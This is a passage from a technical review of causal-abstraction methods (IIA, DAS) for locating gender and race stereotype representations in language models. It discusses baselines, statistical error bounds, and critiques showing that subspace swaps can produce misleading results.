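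The study measures a demographic attribute. "John" goes with "he" by convention, so a model can make this connection without encoding a stereotype about what men do. The same is true of the gender task in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). That task measures the change in the odds of the two pronouns instead of IIA.

Such prompts help locate gender in the model but are poor for isolating it from other information. The base and source differ only in the name, so the label is the model's answer to the source, and a swap that copies the entire activation isn't penalized for copying too much. Nguyen and Tan's pairs are a harder test because the applicants' qualifications also differ, and the swap must leave the base applicant's qualifications unchanged.

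### Counterfactual fairness

In the Stanford honors thesis *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*, Zur (2023) connects IIA to counterfactual fairness. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a protected attribute, such as gender, been different and nothing else about the input changed.

Suppose swapping one part of the activation always has exactly the same effect as changing the person's gender, so IIA is 1 on every pair. If a researcher records the value of that part on a sentence about a man and inserts it into every run, the model treats every sentence as if it were about a man. "He feels happy" and "She feels happy" then get the same output, which satisfies the definition.

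Zur goes further and argues that any fixed value will work, including a vector of zeros. This doesn't follow from a perfect IIA, which only tests values that real inputs produce. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*, both equal to 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the model answers "he" when 2*h₁* + *h₂* is positive and "she" when it is negative. Swapping *h₁* always produces the source's pronoun, so IIA is 1. Fixing *h₁* at 1 makes the answer "he" for everyone. But if *h₁* is fixed at 0, the answer depends entirely on *h₂*, and the model gives the same gendered answers as before. Zero is also the average of the two values of *h₁*, so averaging fails for the same reason. Race averaging could fail in this way too, even in a subspace with a perfect score.

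Zur tested the idea on a version of BERT trained to rate how much joy a text expresses. In pairs of sentences such as "The man is happy" and "The woman is happy", BERT rated the sentence about the man higher 90.4% of the time. DAS found a subspace for gender with an IIA of 87.7%, but the ratings are on a continuous scale and Zur doesn't say in the thesis how close two ratings had to be to count as equal. Zur then fixed the subspace at one of four values: the average for sentences about men, the average for sentences about women, zero, or the midpoint of the two averages.

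| Intervention | Man's sentence rated higher | Average absolute difference | Correlation with human ratings on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 3.82 | 0.692 |
| Average for men | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.647 |
| Average for women | 83.9% | 1.42 | 0.644 |
| Zero | 66.4% | 0.89 | 0.658 |
| Midpoint | 75.1% | 1.10 | 0.646 |
| Repeated deletion with probes | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.280 |

The last row shows the results of the kind of deletion that Elazar and colleagues applied to grammatical properties. Deletion brought the ratings closest to an even split but ruined the model's performance on its task. Fixing the subspace cut the average difference by 63–80% and reduced accuracy slightly. The reduction is useful, but counterfactual fairness requires a difference of zero, so gender was still affecting the output in some other way.

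The attribute swapped in this experiment is stated, since every sentence names a man or a woman. The evidence for an association between men and joy is the 90.4%, not the 87.7%.

### An occupational stereotype in GPT-2

Zur's second experiment comes closer to testing a stereotype. It uses Vig and colleagues' sentence templates, such as "The doctor said that", in which only the occupation suggests a gender. A doctor and a nurse differ in much more than their stereotypical gender, so, as Zur acknowledges, they are not a true counterfactual pair. The hope is that the other differences average out over many pairs of occupations. DAS found a subspace in GPT-2 with an IIA of 0.76.

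These pairs, unlike the ones Trinley and colleagues print, can have different occupations in the base and the source, so a swap can transfer a stereotype. But a subspace that encodes the occupation itself could also produce the score of 0.76.

Fixing the subspace lowered the total effect, Vig and colleagues' measure of bias, from 244.4 to between 8.3 and 16.5. ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change single facts, lowered it to 34.6. The size of these reductions is hard to interpret because the measure averages ratios that vary greatly with the wording of the template, and a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. When Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "woman", "she" was anywhere from 2.5 to 45 times as likely as "he", depending on the template.

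A pronoun after "The doctor said that" may refer to someone other than the doctor, such as a patient. Zur therefore read 30 generated sentences for each version of the model and recorded how often the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation. This rate rose from 0.47 in the original model to between 0.90 and 0.93 after the interventions. Zur calls the rate the underlying bias and concludes from a value of 0.90 that the interventions did not remove it. The published figures don't support that conclusion, because by this definition a higher rate means that more of the pronouns refer to the doctor or nurse, as they must in a test of occupational stereotypes.

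A completion can still contain a stereotype when its pronoun refers to the right person. The model edited with ROME completed one prompt as "The doctor was promoted because she had a baby". This scores as progress on a pronoun-based measure because the doctor is a woman.

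## What a score must be compared with

Zur's score of 0.76 for occupations in GPT-2 and the 85% that Nguyen and Tan report for race in Gemma are not directly comparable, because a swap that changes nothing can score well on one set of pairs and badly on another. So can a swap that makes the model give the same word every time. To interpret a score, a researcher has to know what these uninformative swaps would score on the same pairs.

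### The score with no swap

In the eight-pair example, the model already matches the label on pairs 1 to 4, so it scores 4/8 = 0.5 if the researcher swaps nothing. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, correct for this with the formula

corrected score = (IIA − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the share of labels that the model matches with no swap. In the example, the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

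Mittal and colleagues needed the correction for a puzzle in which hidden rules determine how potions transform stones. Changing one rule sometimes leaves the result for a particular stone and potion the same, so an intervention that doesn't change the model's output can still be scored as correct.

The correction also removes the effect of the mix of pairs. The same swap had an IIA of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.95, depending on how many pairs had matching stereotypes, but its corrected score is 0.5 in all three cases. This equals its success rate on the impactful pairs, because the swap never changes an answer that should stay the same. If it also changed the answer in pair 1, IIA would fall to 5/8 and the corrected score to 0.25. A researcher can distinguish the two kinds of failure by reporting separate success rates for the impactful pairs and the other pairs.

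### Chance and the most common label

A swap may disturb the activation so much that the model's answers become random. Random answers match the label half the time if there are two equally likely answers and a third of the time if there are three. A score clearly above this level rules out random answers, but the swap may still have had no effect.

A score can also fall below chance. If every pair is impactful, a swap with no effect scores 0. In one of Trinley and colleagues' transfer tests, the recency subspace of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.00 on a set made for a different comparison. Random answers would have scored about 0.33, so the model must have consistently given answers other than the label.

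If a swap pushes the model towards one word, the right comparison is the share of the most common label. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, always answering "he" would score 98%. Nguyen and Tan's balanced pairs prevent a constant answer from scoring this high. If all four combinations of original answer and label were equally common, a constant answer and no swap would both score 50%. Gemma's 85% would then become a corrected score of 70%, and Llama's 72% would become 44%.

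### Random subspaces and whole activations

Swapping several hundred dimensions will probably move some information about race or gender, whichever dimensions are chosen. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this argument about deleting subspaces, and it applies equally to swaps. The fair comparison is with a random subspace of the same size at the same layer. If the trained subspace scores much higher, its size alone can't explain the score.

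The trained subspace may still score higher than a random subspace with the same number of dimensions simply because replacing it changes more of the activation. A random subspace with *k* of an activation's *d* dimensions contains, on average, a fraction *k*/*d* of the activation's squared length. For Nguyen and Tan's 500 dimensions out of 2,048, that is 24%, and a trained subspace may contain much more. A stricter control would match this fraction as well as the number of dimensions. It would also use many random subspaces, since a single one may score unusually high or low.

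When only a single dimension is swapped, a random direction is too weak a baseline, because even a poor method would beat it. In Pythia-6.9B, Arora and colleagues found that swapping along a random direction changed the log odds of the two possible next words by 0.01 on average, compared with 9.95 for DAS.

If a trained subspace scores higher than a whole-activation swap, it must be leaving out something that would have made the answer wrong, such as the source applicant's grades. If the two score equally well, the pairs don't show whether the subspace isolates the attribute. In Gemma's admissions decisions, the trained subspace scored higher than the whole activation, which scored higher than a random subspace, at all 20 universities. This is some of the best evidence in the study that the subspace is selective.

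### Results for individual jobs

The ordering was less consistent in Gemma's hiring decisions. The trained subspace did best for most of the 40 jobs, but a whole-activation swap or even a random one sometimes beat it.

In Nguyen and Tan's example of the HR specialist, Gemma showed little racial bias, so changing the applicant's name rarely changed the decision, and the label was usually the answer the model had already given. A random swap did well, probably because it changed nothing important. Nguyen and Tan had balanced the "Yes" and "No" labels for each job, but this does not help if the label nearly always equals the original answer.

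For jobs where the whole-activation swap scored very high, they suggest the opposite explanation. Gemma's decision may have depended almost entirely on race, so copying the source applicant's experience, degree and referrals along with race did not lower the score.

Jobs where the model has no racial bias and jobs where race decides everything are both poor tests of whether the subspace isolates race. When the model has no bias, no pair is impactful, the baseline is 1, and the corrected score is 0/0 for a swap that changes nothing. When race decides everything, a subspace can score perfectly without separating race from qualifications. Nguyen and Tan considered removing such jobs but decided it wasn't worth the work because the overall scores were high, so the overall score includes jobs that don't test the hypothesis.

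### Shuffled labels

Part of a high score may come from training the rotation. To estimate that part, a researcher can shuffle the labels, train a new rotation on the same language model and score it in the same way. In the pronoun example, shuffling the lookup table might change the entry for "nurse" to "he" and the entry for "technician" to "she". If the new rotation scores almost as well, the original score mostly reflects the flexibility of the search. A related check is to run the search on a randomly initialised model.

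Arora and colleagues used a similar control. They replaced the real next words with unrelated ones, such as "dog" and "give", and trained each method to make the model produce those instead. They then subtracted the effect on this control task from the effect on the real task and called the difference selectivity. The table compares swaps along the direction DAS finds with swaps along a probe's direction. The numbers are changes in log odds, not IIA.

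| Model | Effect of DAS | Effect of probe direction | Selectivity of DAS | Selectivity of probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has about three times the effect of the probe direction, but the probe direction is more selective in the six largest of the nine models. Much of DAS's effect in these models therefore comes from its ability to make them produce almost any word. Its selectivity is still well above zero, so it also finds something specific to the real task.

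### Choosing the best layer

Choosing the best layer inflates a score more when there are more layers and fewer pairs. Suppose the true score is 0.75 at each of 14 layers and the researcher estimates each with 200 pairs. The standard error is about 0.03, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 14 estimates will be about 0.80 on average. With 2,880 pairs, it would be about 0.76. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation.

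Trinley and colleagues tested every second layer and chose the one with the highest score on the evaluation set. After full training at that layer, the stereotype scores were often very different:

| Language model | Best layer in the search | After full training on the three sets |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.60 | 0.38–0.56 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.58–0.71 |
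| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.55–0.68 |

Selection can't be the whole explanation, because two models improved, and the pairs and the amount of training also changed. But the score from the search was clearly a poor guide to the later scores. Gemma-2-9B had the highest score in the search but later scored below 0.82, which it would get by always answering "he".

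Nguyen and Tan searched over 250 locations in Gemma, covering all 18 layers at 14 or more token positions, and appear to have picked the best one using the test set. If every location were at chance, the highest of 250 independent scores on the 900 hiring pairs would be about 55%. The reported score was 84%, so picking the best location explains little of its margin over chance.

The usual remedy, as in *PLOT*, is to calculate the final score on pairs that were not used to make the choice. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for the carried 1 in addition problems, using two versions of a model from different training stages. It compared three random starts on a tuning set and scored only the best one on new problems. The score changed from 3.1% to 1.6% for one version and from 9.4% to 12.5% for the other. A separate test set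 removes the upward bias but not the random error, so a score can rise as well as fall. These percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the sets were very small. Even subspaces covering about half of the activation's dimensions failed, so the study found no reliable location for the carried 1.

A score can be inflated if the researcher uses the test pairs to choose the location, even when the training pairs are separate. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 examples and evaluated on 100 others, but at each layer they reported the token position with the largest effect on those 100. They did the same for every method, including the random direction, so the comparison between methods is fair even though each figure is somewhat inflated. For a stereotype score, the test set should also include occupations absent from the training set. Otherwise, the rotation could depend on details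 of the training occupations.

### Error bounds

Most papers report IIA as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps, and gives bounds on the error. If the researcher fixes the number of pairs, *n*, in advance and draws them independently, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true score lies within

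√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of the estimate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The formula makes no assumption about the true score, so the interval is often wider than necessary.

Researchers often look at the results during an experiment and stop when they seem clear enough. Each look is another chance to be misled, and the interval above doesn't account for this. Asiaee divides the 5% error probability δ among all possible stopping points, using 6δ/(π²*n*²) in place of δ after *n* pairs. If the researcher instead picks the best of *K* locations, the simplest correction is to use δ/*K*. The table gives the resulting margins at 95% confidence.

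| Number of pairs | Fixed in advance | Checked after every pair | Best of 250 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the worked example) | ±0.48 | ±0.72 | ±0.76 |
| 900 (Gemma, hiring) | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | ±0.07 |
| 2,880 (a fifth of a pronoun set) | ±0.03 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 |
| 4,860 (Gemma, admissions) | ±0.02 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |

Gemma's scores for race stay far above 50% even after the correction for 250 locations. The results for individual jobs are much less certain. If the 900 hiring pairs were spread evenly over 40 jobs, each job would have about 22 pairs and a margin of ±0.29, so noise could explain many of the cases where a random swap beat the trained subspace. For universities, the margin would be about ±0.09.

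Baseline correction widens the margin of error because it divides the error by 1 − baseline. If the baseline score without any intervention is 0.9, a margin of ±0.03 on IIA becomes ±0.3 on the corrected score. Adding more pairs with matching stereotypes therefore makes a study look larger but adds little information about the stereotype.

Asiaee also uses a method that gives narrower intervals when the results vary little. It simulates bets against each possible value of the true score and rules out a value if the bets against it multiply the initial stake by 20. If the value is correct, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. In one experiment, Asiaee tested whether a network for recognising handwritten digits behaved like a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The estimated score was 0.99. Showing that the true score was at least 0.90 took 64 tests with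 this method and 1,141 with the simpler bound.

The choice of swaps mattered far more than the choice of bound. The smaller network scored 0.99 when each unit was swapped with a probability of 0.1, but 0.69 when the probability was 0.5. An interval around either score is valid only for the distribution of swaps that produced it, so Asiaee recommends stating the distribution along with the score.

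Researchers who notice failures may want to test more pairs of the same kind, which changes the average. Weighting the results corrects this. If pairs with a nurse make up 2% of the intended distribution but 20% of the sample, each should count a tenth as much as it otherwise would.

These bounds describe only the error in the estimate. Asiaee notes that they don't establish whether the hypothesis describes the network correctly. They also assume that the pairs are independent, but the pairs of pronoun texts are not.

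### Finding the inputs that fit

To locate the failures behind an average, *Bucketing the Good Apples* builds the same kind of graph as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did in 2021, linking two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. But it looks for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of possible links are present. It also trains a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, which the 2021 method could not do.

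The main example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate the expression "(A and B) or C". A, B and C are each true or false depending on whether certain tokens in the input match. The hypothesis that a particular activation in layer 7 held the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78.

The graph separated the inputs according to whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is the same as C, so swaps between two such inputs succeed even though the activation holds only C. Swaps between two inputs where "A and B" is true also succeed, but only because the answer is true whatever C is. The failures come from swaps between the two groups. If "A and B" is true in the base and the source's answer is false, the hypothesis predicts "false", but the swap replaces only C, so the model still answers "true".

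The score supports this explanation. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, an activation that holds only C should have an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. Making no intervention would score 0.53, so the corrected score is also about 0.53. The researchers could not have learned from these numbers that the activation held C. Once they had the buckets, they added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable separated A from B.

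Each bucket needs its own no-swap baseline because a bucket can score high for a trivial reason, as with the inputs where "A and B" is true. Another experiment trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but around 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within a bucket of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should not change the language, so making no swap would also score about 100% there.

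The same method could split a stereotype score by occupation. With 60 occupations and one sentence for each, it would need 3,540 swaps, about as many as a normal evaluation. If the buckets were the "he" occupations and the "she" occupations, the swaps would be working only where the pronoun stays the same, so the subspace would not be transferring a stereotype. A bucket that contained nurses, librarians, technicians and plumbers would be much better evidence of transfer, because some swaps within it would have to change "he" to "she" or "she" to "he". If carpenters and surgeons fell outside that bucket, the researcher could check whether the model uses a different subspace for them or whether their entries in the lookup table are wrong.

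## Whether the swap uses the model's own pathway

A swap can beat chance, a random subspace and a constant answer, yet work through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this objection to subspace swaps, and to DAS in particular. A trained subspace can combine two unrelated directions, one that reflects the attribute but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally stays constant. Swapping along the combination turns a difference in the first direction into a change in the second, which changes the output.

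### A perfect score in a toy network

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number *x*, computes the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is 2·0 + *x* = *x*, so the network copies its input. If a part of the hidden layer holds the input, replacing that part's value with its value from a run on *x*′ should change the output to *x*′.

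The first hidden value is disconnected because nothing later in the network uses it. The second is dormant because it is zero for every input, although changing it would affect the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The source and base activations differ by (*x*′ − *x*, 0, *x*′ − *x*), and the part of this difference along the direction is ((*x*′ − *x*)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, 0). Adding it to the base activation gives

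*h*′ = ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

The output is 2·(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′, so IIA is 1 on every pair. The table shows the case where the base is 1 and the source is 5.

| Part swapped | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
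| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping the first or second value alone does not change the output, but swapping along their sum changes it exactly as intended. The third value, which normally carries the input, stays at 1. The change reaches the output only through the second value, which is zero in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues point out that if the axes of the hidden layer are rotated so that (1, 1, 0) becomes one of them, the network appears to copy its input onto that axis and read the output from it. Two other axes then look disconnected and dormant. Calling (1, 1, 0) a false result therefore requires a reason to treat the original three values as the network's real parts. In a transformer, they argue, the boundaries between attention heads and feedforward networks provide such a reason because these components do different kinds of work.

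### Names and facts in GPT-2

The main experiment uses sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that record to copy the other name. The feedforward network in layer 8 contributed very little.

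Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for the name's position inside that feedforward network and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on new names, places and sentence templates. Besides IIA, they measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name more likely.

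| Location | Part swapped | Fall in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feedforward network | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feedforward network | Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

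A matrix converts the feedforward network's 3,072 hidden values into the 768 numbers that the network adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect the network's output. Removing the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect.

No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads. This made little difference. The direction in the residual stream also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads respond to most strongly, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They conclude that DAS found a genuine representation in the residual stream and a false one in the feedforward network.

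The best evidence for the second conclusion is a test with random weights. Makelov and colleagues calculated the effect of the swap with a randomly initialised feedforward network in place of the trained one. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect, although the random network had learned nothing about names. The swap probably works because the feedforward network sits between the heads that record the position and the heads that read it. Makelov and colleagues expect similar false directions in many feedforward networks between two such components. Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem, since 100 dimensions in the layer 8 network gave a fall of 62% and an IIA of 13%.

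They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping in the value along a trained direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole feedforward activation did almost nothing. They also built a one-direction intervention that closely matched ROME's weight edits in layers 20 to 35. Its rewrite score fell below 0.001 without the disconnected part. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

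Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers compute at a token position has to pass through it. They also recommend checks beyond the final answer, such as removing the disconnected part and finding which components write to the direction and read from it.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition is too broad, because removing the disconnected part can make a correct direction look false. Their example is the third value in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as correct. The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this part moves the output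 only 20% of the way from *x* to *x*′.

That figure depends on a vector of length 0.45, but a subspace swap uses directions of length 1. With the correct scaling, the swap moves the output all the way to *x*′, so the test does not reject the third value. It doesn't reject (1, 1, 0) either. Because the network has a single output, the relevant part of both directions lies along (0, 2, 1), and the test gives 100% for both. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions here, but it fails by accepting the false one.

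They also object that an IIA of 4.2% means the search failed, given that GPT-2 answers 91.6% of these sentences correctly. The model's preference for the correct name can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one component that removes half of the preference is important.

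Each argument is reasonable for its own measure. This feedforward direction would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA. But a false direction in the toy network has a perfect IIA, so the low score in GPT-2 is only limited reassurance.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction therefore passes the test if it makes the model give the source's answer for that pair, and many directions can probably do that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS as researchers normally use it, with many training pairs and separate test pairs. The experiment on names doesn't have this flaw.

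Wu and colleagues see the toy network as a case of "multiple abstraction". The network can be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways, and each swap reveals one of them. The rotation of the axes supports this view for the toy network, but the view is less convincing for GPT-2, where random weights produced a larger effect than the trained ones. Whatever the direction in that layer represents, we can infer little from its existence about what GPT-2 learned to do there.

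Part of the disagreement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Whether the swap uses the model's own pathway matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally chooses a pronoun by using a stereotype stored in the swapped subspace, but not if the claim is only that swapping the subspace can control the pronoun.

### Activations that the model never produces

In the toy network, no input produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al.) shows that swaps often create such unnatural activations. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A swap that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem.

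The same effect occurred in language models with Boundless DAS and two other kinds of intervention. The altered activations differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

An unnatural activation can be harmless. Even the correct swap in the toy network produces (1, 0, 5), which is unnatural because the first and third values are equal in every normal run. The mismatch has no effect because the rest of the network doesn't use the first value. An unnatural activation is also harmless if the swap changes only a number's size and later layers depend only on its sign.

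Another example shows how an unnatural activation can mislead. A network decides by the sign of

*y* = *h₁* − *h₂* + ½*h₃* + ½*h₄*

In normal runs *h₁* and *h₂* are always equal and cancel out, so the decision depends on *h₃* and *h₄*. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h₂* from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives the source's decision, *y* = −1, even though *h₃* and *h₄* are unchanged. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

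A misleading swap may also pass a test in one context and fail in another. In a further example, a network with an altered activation gives the expected answer until a value from the surrounding context exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third answer. In normal runs, it switches to that answer only when the value exceeds 1.

One proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that pulls the activation after the swap towards an average of natural activations. These come from inputs that already have the values the causal model assigns after the swap. To test the stereotype hypothesis on the technician, a researcher might average the activations from the same sentence with other occupations whose default is "she".

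In the price task first used to test Boundless DAS, giving this term a small weight brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified version of the term alone gave a distance from natural activations of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and an IIA of 0.9988 instead of 0.997. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 trained subspaces, the distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

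The remedy reduces both harmless and misleading differences, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a swap may still involve hidden pathways even when the distance is small.

### Whether distance reveals a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether swaps use a model's own pathway by building hidden pathways into four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. One task was to continue prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. After a successful swap, they switched the added pathways off to see whether the swap had depended on them.

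Some of the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with these pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly through them. In GPT-2 small, DAS succeeded on 87–91% of examples. A false direction can therefore score highly on a real language model if the model contains a convenient hidden pathway, but the experiment can't show how often such pathways arise naturally.

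On the gender task, two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successful swaps that used the wrong pathway, where 0.5 is chance. The activations from these swaps were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those from successful swaps that used the right pathway. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a similar check and reports that altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and almost the same length. That is good evidence against general disruption of the model, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

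Liu and Chen had more success examining the later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to the range it has in normal runs that end in the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 for pathways that took neurons outside their normal range. Other pathways kept every neuron within its range and made only the combination unusual. The score fell to 0.39–0.70 for these pathways in the three larger models.

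They also tried penalising unusual activity in later layers during training. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of gender successes that came mainly through the visible pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is encouraging for simple gender swaps, but the test is poor at detecting cases in which every neuron stays within its range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80–94% of those in which some neurons left their range.

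### What a false stereotype subspace would look like

A swap can mislead even when it acts on an active pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe swaps that link an unused direction to one that the model regularly uses for something else. For example, the unused direction may separate sentences about men from sentences about women, while the other makes the next verb singular or plural. A swap along a combination of the two could suggest that the model writes "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman" when it doesn't. They found this kind of false feature in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

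The same mechanism could produce a false stereotype subspace. Suppose a model always refers to a worker by the pronoun already used in the text. Its activation contains two numbers. The first, *s*, is 2 for occupations stereotypically associated with women and −2 for those associated with men, but later layers do not use it. The second, *p*, is 1 if the text used "she" for the worker and −1 if it used "he". The model answers "she" when *p* is positive and "he" when it is negative.

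In the base text a technician is "he", so the activation is (−2, −1). In the source text a nurse is also "he", so the activation is (2, −1). The stereotype hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer to "she".

| Part swapped | Activation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | he |
| *s* alone | (2, −1) | he |
| *p* alone | (−2, −1) | he |
| Whole activation | (2, −1) | he |
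| Direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | she |

After a swap along (1, 1), *p* equals the average of its two original values plus half the amount by which the source's *s* exceeds the base's *s*.

If the two occupations have opposite stereotypes, the terms with *s* add up to 2 when the source occupation is associated with women and to −2 when it is associated with men. The average of the original values of *p* is always between −1 and 1, so the answer always follows the source's stereotype. IIA is therefore 1 on all such pairs, even though the model never uses a stereotype.

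Swapping the whole activation shows that the result is false. The two texts differ only in the occupation, so copying the whole activation from the source shows what the model would answer with a nurse in the technician's place, and the answer is still "he". Replacing "technician" with "nurse" in the base text also gives "he". This comparison works only when the occupation is the sole difference between the texts, because a source that also used a different pronoun would change the answer for another reason.

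A trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation and still be part of the model's own pathway, because the rest of the activation may push the output the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS exceeded the whole-activation swap at most locations inside the network. A clearer sign that the direction may not be part of the pathway is a large effect where the whole activation has none, as in GPT-2's feedforward network (46.7% for the direction, −8% for the whole activation). In the residual stream, the two effects were similar (140.7% and 123.6%).

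Other checks could miss this false stereotype. The later layers receive *p* = 1, just as they do when the text contains "she", so Liu and Chen's test would detect nothing unusual. Searching the residual stream instead doesn't help if both numbers are stored there.

Choosing the subspace by a different criterion might help. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. If *s* and *p* vary independently, this method would favour separating them. It would avoid the direction (1, 1), because in this example *s* + *p* determines *s* − *p*.

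Trinley and colleagues searched the residual stream, which makes a disconnected route less likely. In the pairs they print, both texts are about the same occupation, so *s* doesn't vary and this error can't occur. The error becomes possible when a researcher varies the stereotype by using different occupations. The test set should then include pairs that differ only in occupation, and the researcher should report the scores on those pairs for both the whole-activation swap and the trained subspace.

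## How flexible the search may be before every model passes

The false stereotype described above needed only a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, as long as the researcher can reverse it exactly after the swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as a network, some invertible map gives the network an IIA of 1. The test is therefore uninformative when any invertible map is allowed.

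### The theorem

The proof needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the rest of the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
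- The network already answers ordinary inputs correctly.

Text meets the first condition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second, if it computes with unlimited precision. The third is easy to meet when the only possible answers are "he" and "she".

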